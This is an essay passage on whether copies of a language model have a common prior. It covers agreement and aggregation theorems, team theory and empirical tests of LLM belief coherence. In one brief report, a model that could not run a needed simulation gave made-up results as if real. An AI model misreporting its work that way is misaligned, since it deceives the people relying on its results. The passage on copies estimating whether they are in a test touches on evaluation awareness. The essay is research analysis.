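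The copies have a common prior here, so different priors can't be causing the conflict. Both copies want the bet, but this is not common knowledge, as with their earlier bet at even odds. If each learned that the other was willing, both would move to a probability of 0.5 and expect to lose 0.1. We can avoid the conflict by applying the Pareto condition only when it is common knowledge that every member prefers the option.

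### Why the common prior comes out as a conclusion

Nehring (2004), in *The veil of public ignorance*, considers people who already have private information when they sign a contract. They have agreed to compare outcomes by adding up their utilities when nothing is uncertain. The problem is to extend this standard to plans whose outcomes depend on the state. De Clippel (2010), in *Comment on “The Veil of Public Ignorance”*, restates the theorem with two conditions on the group's preferences:

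- **State independence:** if it is common knowledge that plan f produces at least as much total utility as plan g, the group likes f at least as much as g.
- **Interim Pareto dominance:** if it is common knowledge that every member expects more utility from f than from g, the group prefers f.

The model also assumes that members know their own beliefs, that they always give the true state a positive probability, and that for any combination of utilities, some lottery produces it. Nehring proves that the two conditions are compatible if and only if the members have a common prior.

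The conflict without a common prior follows from the betting test. Members who lack a common prior can agree on payments that sum to zero in every state but from which they all commonly expect to gain, like the payments from which both firms in the price war expected to gain 2. By interim Pareto dominance, the group must prefer these payments to no payments. But the payments never change the total, so by state independence the group must like no payments at least as much. The conflict remains even if the payments lower the total. If each firm also had to pay a fee of 1, both would still expect to gain, but their total would fall by 2 in every state.

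If there is a common prior, the group can rank plans by expected total utility under that prior. This ranking satisfies state independence because a plan with a higher total in every state also has a higher average. It also satisfies interim Pareto dominance. If it is common knowledge that every member expects to gain from a plan, then averaging each member's expectations over that member's cells, as in Aumann's proof, shows that the plan has a higher expected total.

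Nehring also shows that no other ranking meets both conditions. Suppose a project earns the two owners 10 in total if the fault is in A and loses them 8 if it is in B, and they split the result equally. Under the prior, the expected total gain is 1. A copy whose log points to A expects its owner to gain 3.2, but a copy whose log points to B expects its owner to lose 2.2 and would refuse the project.

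Now the owners add a side payment: if the logs disagree, the owner whose copy's log points to A pays 8 to the other owner. Each copy gives disagreement a probability of 0.32, so the payment shifts its expected gain by 2.56, to 0.64 if its log points to A and 0.36 if it points to B. Both copies want the project whatever their logs show, so the group must accept it with the side payment. The payment doesn't affect the total, so the group must also accept the project without it. We can divide up any project with a positive expected total in some such way, so the group has to go by the expected total.

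Chambers and Hayashi (2014), in *Preference Aggregation With Incomplete Information*, reach the same kind of conclusion without assuming that the group adds up utilities. They also apply the Pareto condition only when it is common knowledge that one option is better for the members. Their other premise is monotonicity: if the group would prefer plan f's outcome to plan g's in every state, it must prefer f to g. These premises imply that the members have a common prior over the smallest event that is common knowledge, which is the cell of the meet that contains the true state. They also imply that the group ranks outcomes and plans by a weighted sum of the members' utilities, using the common prior to calculate expected utilities.

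An example shows how these premises rule out other ways of comparing outcomes. Two agents each see one private random bit. If the bits match, agent 1 pays 10 to agent 2, and if they differ, agent 2 pays 10 to agent 1. A sponsor also gives each agent 1. Whatever bit an agent sees, it expects to gain 1, so it is common knowledge that both want this arrangement. But one agent always ends up with 11 and the other with −9. A group that strongly dislikes inequality would rather have 0 for both in every state, and by monotonicity it would have to refuse. De Clippel proves that the conflict arises for a very large class of common priors if the group strictly prefers more equal outcomes. So anyone who wants a group to care about equality has a reason to question the Pareto condition, even when the members share a prior.

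The group still needs a common prior if it weights its members' utilities unequally, as long as every member has positive weight. If the group counts firm 2's utility half as much as firm 1's, we can double firm 2's stakes in the bet. The weighted total is then zero in every state, and both firms still expect to gain.

Neither monotonicity nor the Pareto condition involves a prior. The common prior appears in the conclusion because agents without one can all knowingly expect to gain from a plan that is no better for the group in any state. The result shows that a group whose members lack a common prior must violate monotonicity or the Pareto condition, but not that rational agents have a common prior.

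Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, call this result undesirably strong and read it as a refinement of the older impossibility theorems, while Nehring argues that it partly resolves them. Mongin and Pivato's reading fits groups whose members have different priors. Restricting the Pareto condition to common knowledge does not help these groups much, since two duelists can tell each other their odds and still both want to fight. Nehring's reading fits groups whose members differ only in their information, because such a group can respect every preference that is commonly known to be unanimous and still maximize a single expected utility.

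### Complementary ignorance

Members with the same prior and the same utility can still agree on the wrong option. Mongin and Pivato describe a card drawn from a deck with a single Joker. Alice and Bob can bet either that the card belongs to a suit or that it is the Joker, and they will split any winnings. They give probability 0.49 to a red suit, 0.49 to a black suit and 0.02 to the Joker. Alice then learns privately that the card is not from a black suit, and Bob learns privately that it is not from a red one. Each now gives probability 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96, to a suit card, and both want to bet on it, although their combined information shows that the card is the Joker.

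Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance, because Alice and Bob agree only as long as each lacks what the other knows. It is a problem for the restricted Pareto condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which applies here because Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to both outcomes of the bet. Linear pooling also fails, giving the Joker a probability of 0.04. Geometric pooling gives the right answer of 1, but only because Alice rules out black and Bob rules out red. If two copies each read a different log, both logs favor A, and each copy assigns A a probability of 0.8, geometric pooling still gives 0.8, although the two logs together support 0.94.

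One objection is that pooling rules are meant for priors, so Alice and Bob should pool first and update later. Mongin and Pivato answer that the distinction between priors and posteriors is partly conventional, since a prior in one context is a posterior in another. They find it more useful to ask whether an observer can work out the members' information from their posteriors. In the card example this is easy. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) point out that anyone who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the restricted Pareto condition can also see which states each member has ruled out.

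Pivato and Tchouante propose applying the Pareto condition only to bets where private information makes almost no difference, such as a bet on whether a distant decimal digit of some quantity is even. This weaker condition is enough to show that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and it leaves the group free to form its beliefs by whatever method suits the evidence.

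Requiring common knowledge does not prevent complementary ignorance. Suppose Alice always learns whether the card is black, and Bob always learns whether it is red. Then both prefer to bet on a suit card in every state, so this preference is common knowledge even when the card is the Joker. Nehring's ranking also places that bet above a bet on the Joker, which is right if the group must choose between them in advance, since the suit bet wins 98% of the time. A better plan is to bet on the Joker when neither Alice nor Bob knows the card's color, and on a suit card otherwise. This plan always wins, but it requires a message. If the card is the Joker and Alice says she is 96% sure of a suit card, Bob can infer that she has not seen a black one. He already knows the card is not red, so it must be the Joker. The group's choice therefore depends on which plans its members can carry out, given what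 they can tell each other.

### Teams

The economist Jacob Marschak began to study this kind of problem in the 1950s, and in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) he used the word "team" for a particularly simple form of organization. Roy Radner, who later wrote the standard book on the subject with him, defines a team in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2018) as a group whose members have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. The beliefs they share are their priors, because their posteriors differ once they receive their own information.

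Arrow (1982) sets out the general problem in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*. A known probability distribution covers everything the members are uncertain about. Each member receives some information and makes a decision that can depend only on that information. The team must choose all the members' decision rules together, in advance, to maximize one expected payoff.

In Arrow's example, managers each control one resource and don't know how much the others have. In a small numerical version, two workshops make different parts of a machine, and each machine needs one part from each workshop. A machine is worth 1, and a part sells separately for 0.25. Each workshop's stock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (in thousands of parts), and each knows only its own. Parts that a workshop sends for assembly are wasted if they have no match.

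Arrow proves that every manager should send everything up to the same fixed ceiling. With these numbers, the ceiling is 0.5. The team then expects to earn 0.354, compared with 0.333 if both workshops send everything and 0.25 if they sell all the parts separately. If each workshop knew the other's stock, both would send the smaller of the two amounts, and the team would expect to earn 0.417. The workshops should therefore share this information only if doing so costs less than the roughly 0.06 it adds.

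### Patching the same module

The two copies form a team if they have the same prior and the same utility function. Suppose each copy must patch one module, and the repair succeeds only if both patch the faulty one. As before, each copy has read one log, and each log is right 80% of the time, independently of the other.

| What the copies do | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Each follows its own log | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |
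| Both always patch A | 50% |
| One follows its log, the other always patches A | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% |
| Both follow log 1 | 80% |

The last option requires communication. Once the copies share log 1, log 2 cannot improve their choice, because it can at most cancel out log 1 and leave the two modules equally likely. Without communication, the copies do best by each following its own log. Their only alternatives are to patch the module the log does not point to, which does worse, or to choose at random, which cannot beat the best fixed rule.

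The copies have to choose their rules together. If copy 2 always patches A, copy 1 should too, even when its own log points to B, because patching B would then certainly fail. When both always patch A, neither can do better by changing its rule alone, so they could stay at 50% even though 64% is available. Control theorists call such a pair of rules person-by-person optimal. Malikopoulos (2021) explains in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* that the best set of rules for a team always has this property, but a set with this property need not be the best.

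When each copy follows its own log, they patch different modules 32% of the time, even though they have the same prior and utility function. No rule that relies only on what each copy can see would serve them better. Their choices look incoherent to an observer who sees only the patches, because patching two different modules always fails, and a single agent controlling both patches would never do it, whatever probability it gave to a fault in A. The observer could discover that the copies share a prior and utility function by giving both the same log, after which they would always patch the same module.

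The example also shows why a group should be careful with unanimity that is not common knowledge. When log 1 points to A, copy 1 thinks patching A together would succeed with probability 0.8, compared with 0.64 if each copy followed its own log. If both logs point to A, both copies would prefer to patch A together. But each gives a 32% chance to the other's log pointing to B, in which case the other copy would prefer to patch B together. They would have to communicate to find out that they agree before they could act on it.

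In this example, sharing a log is worth 16 percentage points. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models use such opportunities to share information. They built decision problems from legal, financial, medical and software documents, and identified a minimal set of facts that together support the right answer to each problem. They compared one model that had all the facts with a team in which each participant had one fact and a coordinator decided whom to question. Across eight language models, the teams' success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower on average. It fell by another 19.9 points when participants had to find their facts in the source documents.

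Participants in these teams could communicate, so most of the loss probably reflects poor communication rather than a limit like the 64% above. Park and colleagues also found that training can reduce the loss. When they rewarded models only for the quality of the final decision, the decisions improved, and the models learned to coordinate who spoke and what they passed on.

Team theory and the theorems of Nehring and of Chambers and Hayashi require members to have a common prior, but not the same posterior when they act. Copies with posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2 may well have a common prior.

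## Whether shared weights amount to a common prior

Many of the results so far hold only for agents with a common prior. Copies of a model have the same weights, so it is natural to treat the weights as their prior and each copy's context as its private information. This works only if the model responds to new text roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and tests of that have given mixed results.

### Weights as the prior, context as the signal

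Luo and colleagues treat copies of one base model this way. In their experiment, copies of Aloe, a small model tuned for medicine, answered medical research questions. Copies that received the relevant abstract answered 87.6% correctly, compared with 63.1% for copies without it. When one copy in four had the abstract and the group averaged all the predictions equally, accuracy was 71.7%. With one informed copy in 12, it fell to 66.2%.

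Luo and colleagues then had each copy wager on its prediction and combined the predictions in a linear pool, weighted by the wagers. A copy earned money if it scored better than the others, so its best wager was proportional to the advantage it expected. A small network attached to each copy learned from past payouts how much to wager. Accuracy rose to 87.0% with four copies and 87.1% with eight, about as good as the informed copy alone.

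We would expect this if the copies had a common prior. When only one copy has extra information, its posterior already reflects everything the copies have seen, so the other copies' reports add nothing. But the wagers would also work if the copies had no coherent prior, as long as reading an abstract improved their answers.

In a second experiment, with synthetic forecasting problems and copies of Google's Gemma 2, the copy that saw the evidence made much better forecasts but was less confident. Ranking the copies by confidence always put the best forecaster last. An agent that conditions on evidence cannot, in general, expect the evidence to make it less confident. Suppose a copy gives module A a probability of 0.9, and a certain piece of evidence would lower that to 0.5. The copy can give that evidence a probability of at most 0.2, because other evidence can raise its probability for module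 A to at most 1, and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. If evidence nearly always lowers a model's confidence, then either the problems surprise the model, or its forecasts without evidence are not averages of its forecasts with evidence. Luo and colleagues designed the problems so that evidence would often lower confidence, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

### Objections that weaken for copies

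Several objections to the common prior assumption are much weaker when the agents are copies. This is an inference, since the economists who raised them were not writing about language models.

Aumann's critics pointed out that no two people have ever had the same information. Copies of a model can have exactly the same context, because software can duplicate a running conversation. If each duplicate then reads a different log, there was a real moment before their information diverged, which Gul thought people lacked. An experimenter can question the model at that moment and record the probabilities it gives.

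Hanson's argument also applies more easily to copies than to people. Each of his astronomers had to believe their own prior was better connected to the truth than the other's. One training run produced the weights of every copy, so no copy has grounds for thinking it got a better prior than the rest. Nyarko's results on the rarity of common priors require us to name a shared cause, which for copies is the training run.

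All of this removes reasons to expect copies to have different priors, but it does not show that the weights contain a prior.

### The same function is not yet the same distribution

Let f(C) be the probability that a model gives to a fault in module A when its context is C. Copies with the same weights all use the same f. They have a common prior only if there is a single probability distribution p such that

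f(C) = p(A given C)

for every context C that a copy might have. A question about several agents thus becomes a question about one model, namely whether its answers in different contexts fit together.

Suppose copy 1 has read neither log and copy 2 has read log 1. Copy 1 gives each module a probability of 0.5 and thinks log 1 is right 80% of the time. When asked what probability it would give A if log 1 pointed to B, copy 1 answers 0.2. But when the same model reads a log that points to B, it gives A a probability of 0.4. When the log points to A, it gives A a probability of 0.8, as it should.

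The two copies can now make a deal that both like. If log 1 points to B, copy 2 pays 0.30 to copy 1 for a ticket worth 1 if the fault is in A. If log 1 points to A, copy 1 pays 0.02 to copy 2. Copy 1 expects to gain 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.04. Copy 2 expects to gain 0.10 if its log points to B and 0.02 if it points to A. Both copies expect a gain whatever the log shows, so by the betting test they have no common prior, even though their weights are identical.

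This failure would not show up if we gave both copies the same logs. Giving two people the same logs and comparing their answers would help us find out whether they have the same prior. Copies would pass that test almost automatically, because the same function applied to the same text gives the same answer. To test copies for a common prior, we have to compare their answers in different contexts.

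One such comparison uses the law of iterated expectations, under which an agent's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. In the example, copy 1's current probability is 0.5, but the average of 0.8 and 0.4 is 0.6. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies a test based on this law to language models. It also points out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that fail such a test, so an incoherent answer may still be sincere.

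### Drift and order

Researchers can run a similar test without knowing what the model's prior is. In Aumann's example, a person considers every bias of a coin equally likely and has seen one head. The person's probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. If that toss comes up heads, the probability rises to 3/4, and if it comes up tails, it falls to 1/2. The weighted average of these is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so on average the person expects no change, which is called the martingale property.

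The order of the tosses should not matter either. Heads followed by tails has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does tails followed by heads. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on its order. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster who treats sequences of every length this way predicts exactly like someone with a prior over the coin's bias who updates by Bayes' rule. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, so a model that drifts cannot be a Bayesian of this kind. Exchangeability also means that two copies should reach the same posterior after reading the same logs in different orders.

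In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) looked for drift in models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. They showed each model the results of 50 coin tosses, had it continue the sequence many times, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian forecaster. Over 25 further tosses, most models behaved much like the Bayesian forecaster; GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 tosses, they deviated more often. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models' learning from examples in the context is not Bayesian.

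Long sequences are a severe test, because a 1% chance of an error at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps. The models are also several generations old, and few people use a language model to continue a series of coin tosses.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had small open models answer the same question repeatedly in one context. Repeating a question provides no new evidence, so the average probabilities should not change. Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift largely disappeared when the researchers first showed the model five answers it had given independently. Training the model further on its own later answers also reduced the drift.

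Kim and colleagues stress that a model can have the martingale property without being Bayesian. The property also constrains only the average over many runs. One run may draw answer A several times and become more confident in it, while another does the same with answer B. The average stays the same, even though each run has treated its own random draws as evidence. Two copies could therefore pass this test and still settle on different beliefs.

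The order of questions can also change a model's conclusions, even when the questions supply no evidence about the case. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and then said that one of the two had recently performed surgery. The models also had to estimate how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, and they almost always answered 0% for nurses. By Bayes' rule, the person who performed surgery must then be the doctor. Claude drew that conclusion with 100% confidence in all 210 conversations when it gave these estimates at the start, but its median answer was 95% when it gave them at the end.

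*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured the correlation between models' changes in probability and the changes that Bayes' rule predicts. Across five model families, the correlation was generally higher for larger models and for those with better benchmark scores. However, correlation can miss errors in the size of updates, since updates that are always half the right size correlate perfectly with the right ones.

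*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined the size of belief updates in models playing games. In early rounds, beliefs the researchers inferred from a model's internal activity followed Bayes' rule much more closely than its stated beliefs. As the games went on, updates became smaller and less Bayesian. If the same happens on long jobs, copies that start close to a common prior could move away from it as their contexts grow.

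### Dutch books across separate conversations

These studies mostly follow a model through a single conversation, whereas copies run in separate ones. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared the two situations. They took forecasting questions about politics, business and other current events and asked for the probabilities of logically related events. In one condition, they asked each question in a new conversation. In the other, they asked the related questions one after another in the same conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers.

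The study used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules of probability. All the answers in this table come from Gemini 2.5 Pro in separate conversations:

| Rule | Events | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026; China does not | 35% and 88% |
| A narrower event is no more likely than a broader one that includes it | Nvidia's share price closes below $150 on some day in 2026; it closes below $140 | 80% and 90% |
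| Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | A conflict between India and Pakistan causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027; its death toll reaches four figures | 3% and 10% |

Each violation makes a Dutch book possible. Suppose two copies manage money for the same owner, and each buys a ticket at the price it considers fair. One pays 35 for a ticket that pays 100 if China blockades Taiwan, and the other pays 88 for a ticket that pays 100 if it doesn't. The owner has spent 123 and will get back 100 either way.

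Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Only the first two reasoned before answering. Across separate conversations, more than half the scenarios led to a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation of their beliefs that separate conversations could share.

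This is nearly a direct test of whether copies have a common prior. Each new conversation is a copy, and the copies had no private information, because their contexts differed only in the question. If the weights gave the copies a common prior, their answers should have fitted a single distribution.

The low rates within one conversation do not show that a single copy has a stable prior either. A copy that can see its earlier answer of 35% can produce a consistent second answer by subtracting it from 100%. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) draws a similar distinction using a game where a user tries to guess an object the model has secretly picked. The model's answers may contradict each other, or they may stay consistent while the object its internal state favors changes.

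Smolin and Wilder reached a more favorable conclusion about coherence, partly because they tested only how well one degree of belief predicts a model's answers. For the most capable models, that degree of belief ranked the answers to a given prompt correctly in 80% to 95% of comparisons between cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election and a non-Democrat a 55% chance. Those probabilities allow a Dutch book, but a model with a degree of belief slightly below 50% and a little noise in its answers would also give answers like these.

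### Updating from a prior in the prompt

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update correctly when they are given the prior. They built a set of imaginary worlds, called ProteinWorld, in which a model has to identify a protein from measurements. The prompt lists eight proteins and gives the prior probability of each, along with how likely each is to produce any measurement. The correct posterior therefore follows from the prompt alone.

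Without reasoning, all five models in this part of the study soon moved far from the correct posterior, and they ended up giving the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. In one example with four proteins, the correct probabilities after one measurement were 0.967 and 0.033 for the two that remained plausible. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and exactly the correct probabilities with it. Across the whole task, Gemma with reasoning identified proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian.

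Filbry and colleagues also created a harder version in which no formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation, but it could not run one and reported made-up results. It gave one protein a probability of 0.85 when the correct value was about 0.26. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.27.

They also used the game of twenty questions, where the model has to come up with possible animals itself and judge how likely each is to fit an answer. The ideal Bayesian in this test relies on the model's own judgments, so the test measures only whether those judgments are consistent with each other. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

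The success in ProteinWorld does not support the idea that the weights are the prior, because the prompt states the prior. Two different models that followed the same prompt would share it too. The prompts in the forecasting scenarios don't state a prior, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and its answers in separate conversations conflict. Reasoning and code make copies much better at conditioning on evidence, but they don't ensure that copies start from the same probabilities when the prompt doesn't state them.

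Developers can partly get around this by writing the probabilities down. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for science keep an explicit record of their beliefs and carry it from one conversation to the next. A shared file of starting probabilities would similarly give a group of copies a common prior on the questions it covers.

### How much of the incoherence is noise

If a model gives conflicting answers in separate conversations, its average answers may be incoherent, or they may be coherent while individual answers vary around them.

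Even modest scatter in a model's answers can produce a high rate of Dutch books. Suppose a model's average probability is 50% for an event and 50% for its opposite, but each answer is 45%, 50% or 55% with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Two independent answers add up to exactly 100% only if both are 50% or their errors cancel, which has a probability of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8. So 62.5% of the pairs allow a Dutch book, although the averages are coherent.

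Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation, however small. They used a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the answers, and they give no comparison with averages over repeated conversations. Noise alone could therefore produce violation rates above 50%. The low rates within one conversation don't show whether noise or bias caused the violations, because a copy that has access to its earlier answer can correct for both equally well. The 23-point error on Taiwan is harder to attribute to small fluctuations, but it is one example rather than a typical result.

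Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence about where the scatter comes from. For 30 cases in each of their three fields, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 produce several chains of reasoning per case, and drew several probability reports from each chain. About half the variance in the reports for a given case came from differences between the chains, and the rest from differences among reports that followed the same chain.

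This affects how best to average. Let v be the variance of a single report. If half of it comes from the reasoning, the average of m reports that share one chain of reasoning has variance

v × (1/2 + 1/(2m)),

while the average of m reports that each follow fresh reasoning has variance v/m. With ten reports, these come to 0.55v and 0.1v. Asking one copy ten times after it has finished reasoning therefore removes less than half the variance, while asking ten copies that have reasoned separately removes 90% of it.

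Averaging does not remove a bias that all the copies share, and several of the studies found such a bias. The tests by Falck and Kim and their colleagues average over many runs, so random scatter cannot explain the drift they found. Claude's answers about the hospital shifted consistently with the order of the questions. Smolin and Wilder also found that weaker models often took an action only at a higher probability when the prompt described it as a bet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in their comparison, showed little of this effect.

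Averaging would thus make copies more coherent, but not all of them fully coherent. The remaining incoherence seems to shrink as models improve, but its size in the strongest models of late 2026 is unclear because the three models in the Dutch book test are much weaker. Researchers could measure it by asking each of the 30 sets of questions a hundred times in fresh conversations and checking whether the average answers satisfy the rules.

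Strictly speaking, copies that reach different posteriors from the same evidence have no common prior. Treating each copy's chain of reasoning as a private signal doesn't solve this, because the random draws that lead a copy to one chain rather than another are unrelated to where the fault is, and conditioning on an unrelated event leaves a probability unchanged. A copy that happens on a better argument does learn something, but the standard theory cannot represent this because its agents already know everything that follows from their information. If the copies' average answers are coherent, we can still say that they share a prior and report it with noise.

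### Which copy am I?

Even without noise or bias, copies could disagree in a way that Aumann's model does not cover. Two copies may agree on every fact about the world, including which run is reading which log, while one is certain that it is run 1 and the other is certain that it is not. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own place in the world self-locating. Gilboa's two programs that both contained the line "I am smarter" had such beliefs.

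Whether a run is a test raises the same issue. Suppose a developer uses one prompt in 900 test runs and 100 real ones, and every copy knows this. A copy with no other clue would assign probability 0.9 to being in a test. If all the copies then learned which runs were tests and which run each copy was in, they would agree about every run. Yet 900 of them would be certain, correctly, that "I am being tested" is true, and the other 100 would be certain, also correctly, that it is false. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns events that happen either for everyone or for no one.

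*Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, a blog post explaining the theorem, avoids the problem by assuming that every possible history of the world contains the same number of observers, all with perfect memories and unique serial numbers. Copies of a model can violate each of these conditions. The number of copies may depend on how a job goes, summaries may replace parts of a copy's own history, and the contexts of two runs may contain no text that tells them apart.

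Self-locating beliefs can also affect what copies think about ordinary facts. The best-known example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

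The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2000 that the answer is 1/3. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, heads and tails should seem equally likely to her, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, Monday and Tuesday should seem equally likely. The three possible awakenings must therefore be equally likely, and only one happens if the coin lands heads. David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty knew all along that she would wake up, so in his view waking gives her no evidence about the coin.

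This dispute matters for the agreement theorem because Lewis's answer allows people to share all their evidence and still disagree. Suppose a developer tosses a fair coin and has two slots for running copies. If the coin lands tails, a copy runs in each slot, and if it lands heads, one copy runs in a slot chosen at random. An engineer who doesn't know the result opens one of the slots at random and finds a copy running. The probability of finding one was 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails, so the engineer's probability for heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

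A copy that reasons like Lewis doesn't treat the fact that it is running as evidence about the coin, so it starts with a probability of 1/2 for heads. The chance that the engineer would open its slot was 1/2 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the visit doesn't change that probability. The copy and the engineer both began with the view that the coin was fair, but even if they now tell each other everything they know, the copy will stay at 1/2 and the engineer at 1/3. The philosopher John Pittard used a related case in 2015 to argue that anyone who sides with Lewis must accept disagreements of this kind.

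A copy that reasons like Elga begins at 1/3 and agrees with the engineer. Aumann's framework gives the same answer if we treat the slots as the agents and name them in advance. The copy in slot 1 then learns that slot 1 is running, which had a probability of 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails, so it also arrives at 1/3. If training has instead led a model to reason like Lewis, its copies can disagree with an observer who has the same prior and evidence, even if they update on all other evidence by Bayes' rule.

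## How contexts, memories and tools drive copies' beliefs apart

Copies of a model keep the same weights throughout a job, but their contexts start to differ as soon as they start work. Some of the new text is evidence, like the two logs, and copies with a common prior can disagree when they have read different evidence. But text that is equally likely wherever the fault lies should not change the odds that it is in module A. If such text changes a copy's beliefs about the fault anyway, the copies disagree for a reason unrelated to what they know about it.

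### Random draws and rounding

Copies with the same weights and context can still produce different text because software draws tokens at random and because servers process requests in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed of the random number generator removes the first cause but not the second. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes how the size and makeup of a batch can change that order even when a user's request stays the same.

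If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference in the last digits can reverse their ranking, and the text then continues from a different token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding shifts the token probabilities, so it may matter at higher temperatures too.

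Strictly speaking, identical weights do not even guarantee that two copies apply the same function to their contexts. Other users' requests carry no information about where a fault lies, so a common prior cannot explain this difference. Developers can remove it by accepting lower throughput. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), software from Thinking Machines Lab produced identical output in 1,000 runs of one model but reduced throughput by about 60%. Another team later limited the reduction to about 34%.

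### Chains of reasoning

Random draws matter most when a copy reasons at length before it answers. Smolin and Wilder study their effect with the help of the single degree of belief, z, that they infer from a model's answers. Of their 16 prompts, one asks for a probability, two ask for a rating or a range, and 13 ask for a decision. The written probability varies around z. The log-odds that the model takes an action, such as screening a patient, are

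a + b × log(z / (1 − z)),

where a and b depend on the prompt and b is positive, so a higher z always makes the action more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated these numbers from most of their 500 cases in each field, then used z to predict answers in new cases. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

About half the variance in a model's probability reports for a case came from differences between its chains of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder calculated this share, called the intraclass correlation, from five chains per case and five reports per chain.

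If answers to a case have variance v and answers from the same chain have correlation r, the average squared gap between two answers is 2v(1 − r) when they share a chain and 2v when they don't. With r = 0.5, the typical gap between copies that reasoned separately is therefore about 40% wider than the gap between two answers from the same chain. The width of both gaps also depends on v. Even if every answer lay between 49% and 51%, r would be 0.5 as long as half the variance came from the chains.

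A further experiment shows that copies still have much in common. Smolin and Wilder generated 20 chains per case and gave all 16 prompts after each one. They inferred z from the answers that followed one chain and used it to predict the answers that followed another. These predictions usually kept some accuracy, but predictions from the same chain's answers were generally better, and sometimes much better. It seems that copies share a belief about the case and that each copy's reasoning then moves it some distance from that belief. Both experiments used only Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, which are far behind the strongest models of late 2026.

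### Debate, reading and research

Most copies also take in text from outside. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. In one task, two models from different families debated a moral dilemma or whether to answer a possibly harmful request, for up to ten rounds. In the other tasks, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched political topics on the web. The questions for these tasks came from a set of 51 survey items on subjects such as gun control. The table gives the share of stated positions that changed:

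| Model | Debate | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |

Newer models have since superseded all four. The debate figures are not directly comparable with the others because the debates used different questions. Geng and colleagues attribute the small effect of research partly to research agents keeping short excerpts and summaries rather than whole texts. Measuring only stated positions can understate the effect. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its choices of action in tasks that implied a position.

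Many of these changes may come from shifts in values or from chance rather than from changes in belief. One dilemma is whether the director of an intensive care unit should move a ventilator to a patient who is more likely to survive. A model can reverse its answer without changing any probability if it gives more weight to saving lives and less to keeping promises. Support for a ban on single-use plastics likewise depends on what the ban would achieve and on how much that matters. Some answers may have changed by chance, since a model that is close to indifferent will sometimes answer differently when asked twice.

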